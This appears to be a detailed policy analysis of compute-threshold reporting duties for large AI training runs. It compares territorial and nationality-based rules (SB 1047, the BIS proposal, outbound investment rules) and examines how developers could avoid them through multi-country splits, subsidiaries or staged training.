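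These records would have shown much more about the example run than an energy report, including who the customer was, when it used the machines and whether the operator believed the customer was training a large model. But the operator had to send them only if the Attorney General asked, and the Attorney General would first have had to know which operator to ask. The customer checks also did not cover a company training on its own cluster, because it had no customer. SB 1047 covered such companies through its rules for developers, who had to send the Attorney General a redacted safety plan before training began.

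Section 22604 of SB 1047 applied to a "person that operates a computing cluster" and mentioned neither the operator's nationality nor the cluster's location, so it was not a purely territorial rule. It would most obviously have covered a cluster in California. Whether it would also have covered a Californian company's cluster in Nevada or Norway is less certain.

The penalty was also small for companies of this size. An operator could pay up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. The requirement that operators be able to shut down a customer might have mattered more, since it would have given them a practical way to stop a run if the state obtained a court order.

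### Rules in other host states

There is no clear example of a host state that requires developers or operators to report large training runs on its territory. Governments are writing new rules for data centres, but mostly for other reasons. Singapore plans a Digital Infrastructure Act to make its infrastructure sustainable, resilient and secure against cyberattacks, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Spore announces plans to tighten data centre rules*. Australia's prime minister has said the law will require large AI data centres to underwrite new power supply and put at least as much energy into the grid as they use, according to White & Case's *Australian AI update*. Both governments could learn more about the sites through these rules, but neither needs to know what a customer trains to achieve its aims.

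Such a duty may still exist, because a government could include one in a building permit, an investment agreement or a security rule that it does not publish. That possibility matters for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, India, China and the United Kingdom, where public data-centre laws may not contain all the conditions a large site must meet.

### What an operator can know about a customer's run

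A reporting duty on operators works only if they can find out what they are supposed to report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that cloud providers already record how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, for billing, and that these records show whether the customer could have completed a training run of a given size. The records do not show whether the customer did so. In the example, the same chips could have trained four unrelated models over the same 90 days, each using about 7.8 × 10^25 operations and so falling below the threshold, or they could have run inference the whole time.

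Telling training from inference is getting easier, but neither power draw nor numerical precision is a reliable sign. *AI Sovereignty* notes that training is usually a long, intensive computation with a fairly predictable power draw. However, a busy inference site can also draw a lot of power for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that some developers train large models with the low-precision numbers once associated mainly with inference.

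Two studies from 2026 had more success measuring the hardware itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used physical readings that Nvidia chips already provide, so collecting them did not slow the machines down. The data covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 that did not involve machine learning. The researchers had disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else, and they report highly successful classification. But the method depends on protecting the readings from tampering, which is difficult if the customer or the operator wants to hide the run.

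*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used only signals from the power supply, which an inspector might be able to measure without trusting the chip's own readings. Its classifier first separated AI work from other computing, then training from inference. It recognised 94% to 100% of ordinary training. The researchers also tested attempts to disguise training and added a second check to catch them. The recordings included a model with 14 billion weights, a small fraction of the trillion in the example. These results suggest that an operator could tell that a customer is training a model, but they do not yet show that the method works across 100,000 chips in a commercial data centre.

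Counting the operations used to train one model is a separate problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that chips would need built-in meters to do this, for example by counting clock cycles. Someone must then connect the work each meter records to a particular model. The customer may have trained the model elsewhere first, or may be using several providers at once. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether the data that providers already collect could show that a training run had crossed a compute threshold.

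The simplest solution is to ask customers what they are running. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers collect declarations from customers and compare them with the available data. In the example, the developer would declare a run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and the operator would confirm that the chips, dates and power use were consistent with it. The operator could catch a developer that declared far more work than its chips could perform, but it would have more trouble detecting one that declared four small models instead of one large one.

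A colocation operator knows less than a cloud provider, because its customers own the servers. It can see how much power the servers draw, but it may not know which chips they contain. A territorial duty that applied only to the building's operator would therefore miss information that the servers' owners could easily provide.

### Why a state might choose territory

The main advantage of a territorial duty is that the host state can enforce it. Its inspectors can visit the site, count the servers and read the electricity meters, and its courts can order the operator to cut off a customer. The machines are also hard to move or hide, because a site that needs about 150 MW must have a large power supply and usually a grid connection that takes a long time to arrange. A developer can form a new company much faster than it can build another such site.

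A territorial duty also applies to everyone at the site, whatever their nationality. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and identifies both US and Chinese operators in only five countries, including Norway. A Norwegian territorial duty could bind both groups, while a duty based on American nationality would cover only the US operators.

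It can be hard to work out who runs a data centre. In the same dataset, Richardson and colleagues knew which country each project was in but could not identify an operator for 53% of them. Some projects were only planned and may not have had an operator yet, and the researchers had only public sources, whereas a government could demand the information. Still, a regulator with a territorial rule can start from the site and then find out who is using it.

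A territorial duty imposed by the United States would also cover a lot of hardware. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that the country has 54% of the world's computing capacity. They caution that having a legal claim over a data centre is not the same as controlling it, but the two usually match most closely for the state where the machines are.

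### What a report about a place leaves out

The host state can inspect the computers, but the developer can move the model abroad. If the example model has a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, it takes up about two terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer in under three minutes. After the run, the host state may have a complete record of the site's activity while the developer tests, changes and releases the model in another country.

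Many of the questions governments want to ask also have little to do with the site. The cluster's operator can report the number of chips, but it probably knows little about the model's dangerous abilities or the security of its weights. Only the developer can answer those questions, and it may have rented the machines remotely, without an office or employees in the host state. The host state could make answers a condition of using the cluster. That would give the state considerable power over the developer before and during training, but much less once the developer has the weights and no longer needs the machines.

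The report may also go to a government that has little use for it. If the example company trains in Norway under a Norwegian duty, it would report to Norwegian officials, while its staff, other models and future plans are mostly in the United States. The US government would benefit only if Norway passed the information on. Norway might still want the report for its own security, but a host state competing for data centres has a reason not to add requirements. Richardson and colleagues found reported setbacks in 12% of the projects in their dataset, and political or regulatory problems in the host country were among the most common causes. A notice of a training run would cost a developer little compared with the run, but a developer worried about secrecy might still prefer a country that did not require one.

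## Which duty still reaches a run that moves abroad?

Suppose the example company moves only the computation to a country that requires no report, and keeps its Delaware incorporation and its California staff. A duty based on American nationality still applies because the company is still American, but one based on American territory no longer does because the chips are abroad.

The cases below test how far that simple answer holds. The nationality-based duty in them is the rule BIS proposed in September 2024. The territory-based duty is invented, since there is no clear example of a real one. It requires anyone who performs more than 10^26 training operations on computers inside a country to report the run to that country's government.

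### Moving the whole run

In the simplest case, the company rents 100,000 chips from a Norwegian operator and controls them from California. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, the company must report the run to BIS. It may not have to report the cluster, because a company that only sends instructions over a network has arguably not acquired, developed or come into possession of it. The Norwegian operator has no duty to report to BIS either, so BIS would have to ask the company which machines it was using.

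An American territorial rule would not apply unless Congress wrote it to cover runs controlled from the United States. The company could avoid that version fairly easily by having a few engineers in Oslo start and supervise the run. A Norwegian territorial rule would apply, and Norwegian officials could compare the company's report with the operator's records.

If the company buys the Norwegian site instead of renting it, it must report the cluster to BIS as well as the run. This assumes the site has slightly more than 100,000 chips, because exactly 100,000 would equal the cluster threshold without exceeding it. Norway's rule would still apply, but Norwegian officials would lose an independent check because the developer and the operator would be the same company.

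The Delaware company would still owe BIS the report even if its Oslo branch hired the engineers, signed the electricity contract and ran the training. Using a Norwegian subsidiary instead might change that, but the reason would be the subsidiary's legal form rather than its location.

The result is very different for a foreign developer that leaves the United States. Suppose a Norwegian lab trained its last model in Virginia and trains its next one in Sweden. The BIS proposal apparently never covered the lab itself, so the lab would not have to report to the US government under that rule before or after the move. A US territorial rule would cover the run in Virginia but not the one in Sweden. Norway could still require a report under a nationality-based duty, and Sweden could under a territorial one.

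The table adds a fifth case, in which the US company splits its run equally between the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden.

| Case | US duty based on nationality | US duty based on territory | Host state's duty based on territory, if it has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company rents a cluster in Norway | Applies to the run | Does not apply | Applies |
| US company owns a cluster in Norway | Applies to the run and the cluster | Does not apply | Applies |
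| US company's Oslo branch trains in Norway | Applies to the run | Does not apply | Applies |
| Norwegian lab moves from Virginia to Sweden | Does not apply before or after the move | Applies in Virginia, stops after the move | Applies in Sweden |
| US company splits its run across four countries | Applies to all 3.1 × 10^26 operations | Does not apply: 7.8 × 10^25 operations in the US | Does not apply: 7.8 × 10^25 operations in each country |

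If the US government mainly fears losing track of American companies, a nationality-based duty serves it better. A territory-based duty covers foreign labs, but only while they train in the US. Even a rule that combined the two would not cover the Norwegian lab training in Sweden.

### Splitting the run between countries

In the split case, each country hosts 25,000 chips and about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. The developer needs at least four equal parts to avoid the territorial reporting duties, because with three, each country would host 1.04 × 10^26 operations and every territorial rule would apply. The sites would still be visible, since each would draw up to about 38 megawatts and the energy and registration rules in Sweden and Norway would cover it. But nobody would owe those governments a report about training.

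Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this tactic "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run into smaller workloads on different cloud providers to stay below a threshold. They suggest that a provider might detect it from how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses. That would be difficult unless providers shared information, which in the example they would have to do across four countries. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely developers are to try it.

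A developer could also train the model in one country after another. It could use 100,000 chips in the first country for 22 or 23 days, copy the unfinished model to a second country and continue there, and then repeat the move twice. Each of the four countries would again host about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. The training software's records might be several times larger than the two terabytes of weights, but a fast connection could still transfer everything in well under an hour. Finding four clusters of 100,000 chips that are free in the right order would be harder.

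How well a nationality-based duty handles a split depends on whether its threshold applies per model or per run. The order in the Federal Register (2023) set a per-model threshold, so the four parts would clearly add up. The BIS threshold was per run, but four sites working on one model at the same time are one run on any sensible reading. If the model moved every three weeks, the company could try to argue that it had carried out four separate runs, which it could not do under a per-model rule. The argument is weak even under the BIS threshold, because BIS defined a run broadly and the learning continues in the next country.

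Territorial rules could also count operations performed abroad. Norway could require a report from anyone who performs part of a model's training in Norway if the whole training exceeds 10^26 operations. If all four countries had this rule, each would receive a report on the full 3.1 × 10^26. Norway would probably also need a minimum for the part performed there, so that an hour of testing in Oslo did not trigger the duty. It would also have to rely on the developer's account of the three quarters of the run that took place elsewhere.

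Splitting a run across countries works only if the run is not far above the threshold. One design by Epoch AI, described below, has 23 sites performing a total of 5 × 10^28 operations. The average site would perform about 2.2 × 10^27, more than 20 times the threshold, so a territorial rule would apply at nearly any site of that size. If leading runs keep growing and the threshold stays at 10^26, developers will have to split a run across more and more countries to avoid reporting it.

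### When do several sites count as one cluster?

For the duty to report clusters, the order counted only machines in a single data centre. None of the four sites in the example would qualify, because each has a maximum of 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second, a quarter of the threshold. The order used the same test in its instructions on foreign customers of US cloud providers, so a foreign developer could have avoided that report too by splitting its run across data centres.

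BIS dropped that requirement. Its proposal covered "transitively connected" machines, meaning that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them. If the US company owned all four sites and joined them with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, it would apparently have one cluster of 100,000 chips in four countries, and one more chip would make the cluster reportable. The proposal did not specify whether a transatlantic fibre counts as "data center networking", but BIS would have had little reason to drop the requirement if links between sites did not count.

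The new wording is better, but it still depends on a fast link, and newer training methods can work with much slower ones. If a company connected its four clusters at 5 gigabits per second, neither wording would require it to report them, even if they were training one model together. The duty to report the run does not depend on link speed.

### How far apart can the computers be?

The usual way to train at several sites is data parallelism. Each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After every step, the sites exchange their calculated changes to the model and average them, so that all the copies stay the same. A step may take only a few seconds, and the chips can sit idle during the exchange.

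With good enough links, this works over long distances. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible network of 23 data centres near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, with 4,800 km of fibre and 10 gigawatts of power. The sites would exchange updates about every five seconds. The main difficulty is the amount of data, because the imagined model has 72 trillion weights. Distance matters less, since a signal needs only about 24 milliseconds to travel the whole network. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI still estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would delay a 100-day run by no more than five days. Those figures assume fibre buried along American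 highways, and a link of that capacity under an ocean would be a much bigger project.

Companies have already split training between sites on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Kryś and colleagues add that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in several data centres, but neither company has published how far apart those data centres are. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

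Other researchers have tried to reduce the amount of data the sites must exchange. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its changes with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a newer version from Google in which the sites do not have to wait for each other. Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

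Suppose the developer in the example run processes 63 million tokens per step, the largest batch that Epoch AI reports for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. Training on 52 trillion tokens would then take about 825,000 steps, or one every 9.4 seconds. If the sites exchanged two terabytes after every step and the exchange could add no more than 5% to the training time, each link would need about 34 terabits per second, a sixth of MAREA's capacity. If they exchanged changes only every 500 steps, and sent them while the chips continued to work, each link would need about 3.4 gigabits per second, which is within the range the Google team used. The estimate is rough, and the example model is about 80 times the size of the one in the test, but the link between Virginia and Norway does not seem to be the obstacle.

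Fewer exchanges can make the training less effective. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which going from one site to eight with DiLoCo had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A developer can compensate by training for longer, but that takes more operations. If the example company needed 29% more operations to reach the same quality, each of the four countries would host more than 10^26 of them and the split would no longer avoid the territorial rules. The newer results suggest a smaller loss. In the Google team's tests, models scored 64.1% on average with the new method and 64.4% with the conventional one.

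Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. In this later stage of training, a model produces many answers, software scores them and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The answers can come from machines that have a slightly outdated copy of the model, so the sites don't need to be closely synchronised. In a run called INTELLECT-2, the startup Prime Intellect used four times as much computation to produce answers as to update the weights. If the whole example run had this ratio, the country where the weights changed would host only about 6 × 10^25 operations. Machines in the other countries would be answering questions, which looks like ordinary use of a finished model. A territorial rule would need to specify whether producing those answers counts as training.

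In all these cases one organisation controls the run. Kryś and colleagues use a different term, *decentralised* training, for runs in which many people or small companies contribute computers without a central coordinator. Startups have trained models with around 10 billion weights using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI estimates that the largest such runs use between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest frontier runs. Their compute has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade.

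For a reporting duty, however, whether a run passes a fixed threshold matters more than how it compares with the frontier. Runs that started at 6 × 10^23 operations and grew 20-fold each year would pass 10^26 in less than two years. Both kinds of duty would then be hard to apply, because the contributors might have dozens of nationalities, no country might host more than a small part of the work, and it might be unclear who the developer was. The duty would most naturally fall on a startup that organises the run, and most projects still have one.

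### Where the chips are and who owns them

The share of AI computing located abroad limits how much training could leave the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs and production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. This leaves about 18% for all other countries. Richardson and colleagues cited a lower US share, 54%, for data centres in general.

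Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%. An older comparison by location, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered 500 systems and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China.

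| What the estimate measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Location of large AI systems, 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| Owners of AI compute, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's data on clusters are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures it in gigawatts, gives China about 11%.

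The American shares by location and by owner are close, but the two kinds of duty may cover different computers, because American companies own data centres abroad and foreign companies own some in the United States. Neither share measures how much training American developers do, since a French or Japanese lab may rent from Amazon and an American lab may rent from a foreign company.

Countries outside the United States and China still have enough capacity for many runs like the example. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. If 18% of that capacity were outside the United States and China, it would equal about 2.8 million H100s, or 28 times the example cluster. These chips are spread over many countries and most are probably busy, so a developer could rent 100,000 connected chips for three months in far fewer than 28 places.

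That number will probably grow. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and companies rather than states appear to own most of them. Europe 2031 forecasts that by 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute, and countries outside Europe, the United States and China about 11%. It says multi-gigawatt projects in these other countries may be riskier than those in the United States or Europe, but that developers also plan sites of several hundred megawatts in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan.

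### Why training moves, and what keeps it at home

Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia is a documented example of large-scale offshore computing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may also have acquired advanced Nvidia chips themselves, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One source in the supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips passed through this loophole.

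Companies make these arrangements to get access to chips. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without importing them. Reporting duties would apply as they do in the Norwegian case. A Chinese duty based on nationality would cover a Beijing company's run in Malaysia, but a Chinese territorial duty would not. A Malaysian territorial duty would also cover the run, if Malaysia had one. Neither of the two American designs would apply, even though the chips came from an American company. In November 2026 the US government used its export rules to restrict this kind of remote use.

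American developers have less need to go abroad for chips, but they may go for electricity. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. The example site, at about 153 megawatts, is a little below that threshold. Each of the 23 power plants in Epoch AI's design also has between 300 and 800 megawatts of spare capacity, though Epoch AI doubts that these plants could supply that much in practice. A developer short of power for a run of this size therefore has reason to look elsewhere in the United States before looking abroad.

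Export licensing restricts where a developer can move a run. ABC News reports that the US government now places additional licensing requirements on sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk that the chips will end up with unauthorised users. An American developer building a cluster in one of these countries could need approval from BIS, the same agency that would have received its reports, though renting an existing cluster might avoid the wait for approval.

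Moving also creates security risks. In data parallelism, every site needs a full copy of the model, so the company that splits its run across four countries has to protect the weights in each one, under a different government. A war can also put a region's plans in doubt. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the global expansion of AI computing, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

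Splitting a run also adds network links that can fail, and the developer has to deal with different permits and regulators at each site. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get one, and to connect distant sites mainly when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. The example run needs less than a fiftieth of that, so there would be little technical reason to divide it between four countries. A regulator who discovered such a split could reasonably ask why the developer had chosen it.

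Avoiding the paperwork is a poor reason to move. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example run would cost about $432 million, so a foreign site that was just 1% more expensive would add more than $4 million. BIS estimates the reporting work at about eight weeks of one employee's time per company. A developer would need a stronger reason to move, such as fear that its plans would leak or that its reports would lead to new restrictions.

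The search for chips is enough to explain the documented moves to Southeast Asia, so they do not show that reporting duties drive training abroad. American experience does not settle the question either. The survey BIS sent out in January 2024 went to companies, so an American developer with offices in California could not have escaped it by training in Norway, and the permanent rule never took effect. A developer may still have moved a run abroad to keep it secret without telling anyone, and it would probably have had another reason to give publicly, such as cheaper power. Better evidence would come from a country that introduced a territorial duty at around 10^26 operations, if developers there began to book their largest runs abroad while keeping smaller ones at home.

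## How can a developer escape a duty tied to its nationality?

A nationality-based duty follows a company abroad, but it may not apply if a company of another nationality trains the model. Suppose the people in California who want the model keep the example run the same size and change only who trains it. They could use a foreign subsidiary, pay an unrelated foreign company, or re-incorporate the parent abroad. They could also have two companies train the model one after the other, each staying below 10^26 operations. Under the rule BIS proposed in September 2024, much depends on the meaning of one verb.

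### What does "conducting" a run mean?

The proposal in the Federal Register requires a report from a covered U.S. person "conducting" a run above the threshold. BIS defined a training run but not this word. Conducting a run could mean operating it: starting the software, watching for faults and restarting after a crash. It could mean directing it, by choosing the data, the model's design and the length of training. Or it could mean ordering the run and paying for it. Usually one company does all of this, so the difference doesn't matter. Here it does:

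| Who trains the model | Conducting means operating | Conducting means directing | Conducting means ordering and paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian subsidiary with its own engineers | No report | Parent reports if it makes the technical decisions | Parent reports if it ordered and funded the run |
| Unrelated Norwegian contractor | No report | US company reports if it makes the technical decisions | US company reports |
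| Same company, re-incorporated in Norway | No report from the company | No report from the company | No report from the company |
| Foreign affiliate, then US parent, each below 10^26 | No report | Parent reports if it directs both stages and they count as one run | Parent reports if it ordered both stages and they count as one run |

The preamble supports a broad reading. In its request for comments, BIS describes the reportable activities as "developing" a model or intending to do so. A company that designs a model, pays for the training and receives the weights is developing it in the ordinary sense, even if another company operates the machines. But a court would give more weight to the regulation itself than to the preamble. The criminal penalty applies only to willful failures, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a company that had followed a plausible narrow reading on its lawyers'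 advice.

BIS defined "knowledge" by reference to the export rules, where it includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, but the reporting duty never uses the word. BIS could have required a report from any covered person with knowledge that an affiliate was conducting a run, which would have removed much of the uncertainty about subsidiaries.

The operating reading would also cover American engineers employed abroad. An American engineer at a Norwegian lab might have to breach an employment contract to notify BIS, and would have to keep confirming for seven quarters after leaving the lab that there was nothing to report. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, but an American who personally led a run for a foreign employer could not be sure of being exempt.

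### A foreign subsidiary trains the model

Suppose a Delaware company's Norwegian subsidiary hires its own engineers, rents the chips and owns the weights. The subsidiary is not a covered U.S. person, so BIS would have to show that the Delaware parent also conducted the run.

US courts have faced a similar problem in environmental law. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court considered when a parent company is liable for pollution at its subsidiary's factory. It held that the parent was directly liable as an operator only if it had itself managed, directed or conducted the operations related to the pollution. Owning the subsidiary and supervising it in the usual way was not enough. That case concerned a different statute, but a court interpreting the BIS rule might also look at what the parent's staff did rather than how many shares the parent owned.

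Under that approach, the parent would probably have to report if engineers in California chose the data, adjusted the training and decided when to stop, but probably not if staff in Oslo did all this and the California office only approved the budget. To use this route safely, a developer therefore has to move real technical work abroad, which is much harder than registering a company there.

BIS might also learn about the run indirectly. After a company files a notice, BIS's questions must cover "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training or developing dual-use foundation models, and the proposal does not limit them to the run or cluster in the notice. If the parent reported a new cluster in Virginia, BIS could also ask about the subsidiary's run in Norway. But if the parent had nothing of its own to report, BIS would not send the questions.

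### An unrelated company trains it under contract

In this version, the US company pays a Norwegian lab to train the model, and the lab then licenses the model to the company. That differs from renting chips, where the US company trains the model itself on someone else's machines. Many arrangements fall in between. For example, a cloud provider's engineers might start the run and tune the software while the customer supplies the data and the design. The proposal does not specify at what point the customer no longer counts as conducting the run.

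If the contract made the lab the US company's agent and the lab followed the company's instructions, a court could treat the lab's work as the company's own. If the lab only promised a model that reached certain test scores, and made the technical decisions itself, BIS would have a weaker case.

Receiving the finished model would not trigger a report either. The proposal covers "coming into possession" of a large cluster, but not of a large model. A US company could buy the Norwegian lab after the training had finished without having to report the completed run.

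A frontier developer has good reasons to avoid this route. It would have to give its data and training methods to an outside company, which would own the resulting weights. The arrangement is better suited to a company that wants a custom model than to one whose business is building models.

### The parent re-incorporates abroad

The owners could form a Norwegian company and exchange their Delaware shares for shares in it, making the Delaware company its subsidiary. But the Delaware company would still be a covered U.S. person, so the duty would remain unless it also handed over the training, including the contracts for the cluster and probably the engineers.

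The Norwegian parent could then keep its head office in California and train on chips in Virginia without having to report as a company, because BIS's definition has no headquarters test. The engineers in California would still be covered as individuals located in the United States, but they would have to report only if BIS adopted the operating reading.

BIS defined a "company" to include its "legal successor or representative", but this probably would not extend the duty to the Norwegian company. Only covered U.S. persons must report, and an entity qualifies only if it exists under US law. If the change took place during a run, it is also unclear whether the new company would have to answer questions that BIS had already sent.

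The new company would escape the automatic duty, but BIS could still send it a compulsory survey under the older rules.

### Two companies train it in stages

Suppose a foreign affiliate trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and its US parent continues the training with another 3 × 10^25. On the example cluster, the two stages would take about 26 and 9 days. The training uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company performs more than 10^26.

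The per-model threshold in Executive Order 14110 would have covered this, but the BIS threshold is per run, and the proposal has no clause on adding up stages. BIS could argue that the model went through one continuous learning process and the parent conducted the last part. The company could reply that pre-training and fine-tuning are different processes, carried out by different companies. That reply is stronger here than when one company moves an unfinished model between countries.

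Adding up the computation used in every stage would close this gap, and a 2026 bill discussed below does so. But a US company that fine-tunes a publicly downloadable foreign model may not know how much computation the original developer used. A drafter could require the company to count earlier training that it knows about or could reasonably estimate. Within one corporate group, the parent can ask its subsidiary for the figure.

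This route becomes awkward for larger models. For the example run, the group would need at least four separate companies.

### Rules that already include foreign subsidiaries

US sanctions have used ownership-or-control tests for decades. The Cuban Assets Control Regulations of 1963 bind foreign subsidiaries directly, because they cover organisations that US persons own or control, "wherever organized or doing business". Congress extended the Iran sanctions to foreign subsidiaries in 2012. The Iran regulation counted a foreign company as owned or controlled if a US person held at least 50% of its equity by vote or value, held a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controlled its actions, policies or personnel decisions. It imposed the civil penalties on the US parent, which made the rule easier to enforce.

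The outbound investment rule, 31 CFR Part 850, which restricts US investment in certain Chinese technology companies, is a closer model for a reporting duty. Treasury issued it in October 2024, a month after BIS published its proposal, and defined a US person in almost the same words as BIS. But the rule also covers controlled foreign entities, which are foreign companies with a US parent. A parent generally holds more than half of the owners' or the board's votes, or manages the entity as its general partner.

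Under the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*, a U.S. person must notify Treasury of certain transactions that it or its "controlled foreign entity" makes. A parent must also "take all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" a subsidiary's transaction that would be illegal for the parent. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that Treasury considers whether the parent and subsidiary have a compliance agreement and whether the parent has used its rights as a shareholder. BIS could have adapted the notification clause by requiring a covered U.S. person to report the applicable activities of its controlled foreign entities as well as its own.

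Part 850 sets compute thresholds alongside tests based on what an AI system is for. A US investor must notify Treasury of a covered investment if the Chinese company is developing a system trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule prohibits the investment above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data. The investor therefore has to find out how much computation the Chinese company used, and it may have little access to information in China. A parent would find it much easier to report its own subsidiary's training.

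The rule also deals more clearly with Americans who work for foreign companies. It prohibits a US person from "knowingly directing" a foreign company's transaction if the transaction would be illegal for a US person. The ban covers officers, directors and executives who take part in the decision, but not those who recuse themselves. A similar clause in a reporting rule could cover an American who runs a foreign lab without covering every American engineer there.

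Treasury is replacing Part 850. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would implement a new statute that Congress added to the Defense Production Act. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), the October 22 proposal would prohibit US investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The compute thresholds would then matter much less. Comments are due by December 7. The current rule applies until Treasury issues final regulations, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

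The new statute could support a future reporting duty, because Congress has accepted within the DPA itself that AI development abroad matters to US security. But Congress did so in a separate title about investment, and a court could take this as a sign that the Act's general power to require reports does not cover AI development abroad.

Surveys of US direct investment abroad use a much lower ownership threshold. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis requires US parents to report on foreign companies in which they hold at least 10% of the votes, directly or indirectly. Parents provide figures such as sales, employment and research spending. The information is for statistical and analytical purposes, so BIS could not simply use these surveys to enforce an AI rule. But the surveys show that parents can report regularly on foreign affiliates they do not fully control.

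A 10% ownership threshold would probably be too low for training runs. A US investment fund with 12% of a Norwegian lab would have to report on the lab's next model, although the fund might know little about the model and have no right to more information. Several US investors might also have to report on the same run. A 50% threshold avoids most of these problems but leaves out a joint venture in which the US developer holds 49% and makes all the technical decisions. Adding a control test, as in the Iran sanctions, would cover that case but cause more disputes.

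Ownership tests do not solve the other problems. The table below shows how each possible addition to the BIS proposal would affect the four routes. The entries apply if the re-incorporated company keeps its head office in California and "conducting" has its narrowest meaning.

| Addition to the rule | Subsidiary | Contractor | Re-incorporated parent | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US parent reports for companies it owns at least 50% | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
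| Ultimate-parent test | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Whoever orders a run must also report it | Covered if the parent ordered it | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| All training of the same model counts | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last three additions together would cover all four cases. The ultimate-parent test would have to supplement the incorporation test, because replacing it would exclude developers that the BIS proposal already covered, such as one incorporated in Delaware with a Norwegian parent.

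### The ultimate-parent test in the chip rules

BIS has used an ultimate-parent test for chip exports since November 17, 2023. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by having its Malaysian subsidiary place the order.

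Later changes made the rule harder to follow. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the most advanced chips into another section as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced worldwide licensing. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that the announcement did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule or change the older requirements. But the older requirement was now in a section that BIS had partly stopped enforcing, so some companies could have read the announcement as covering that requirement too.

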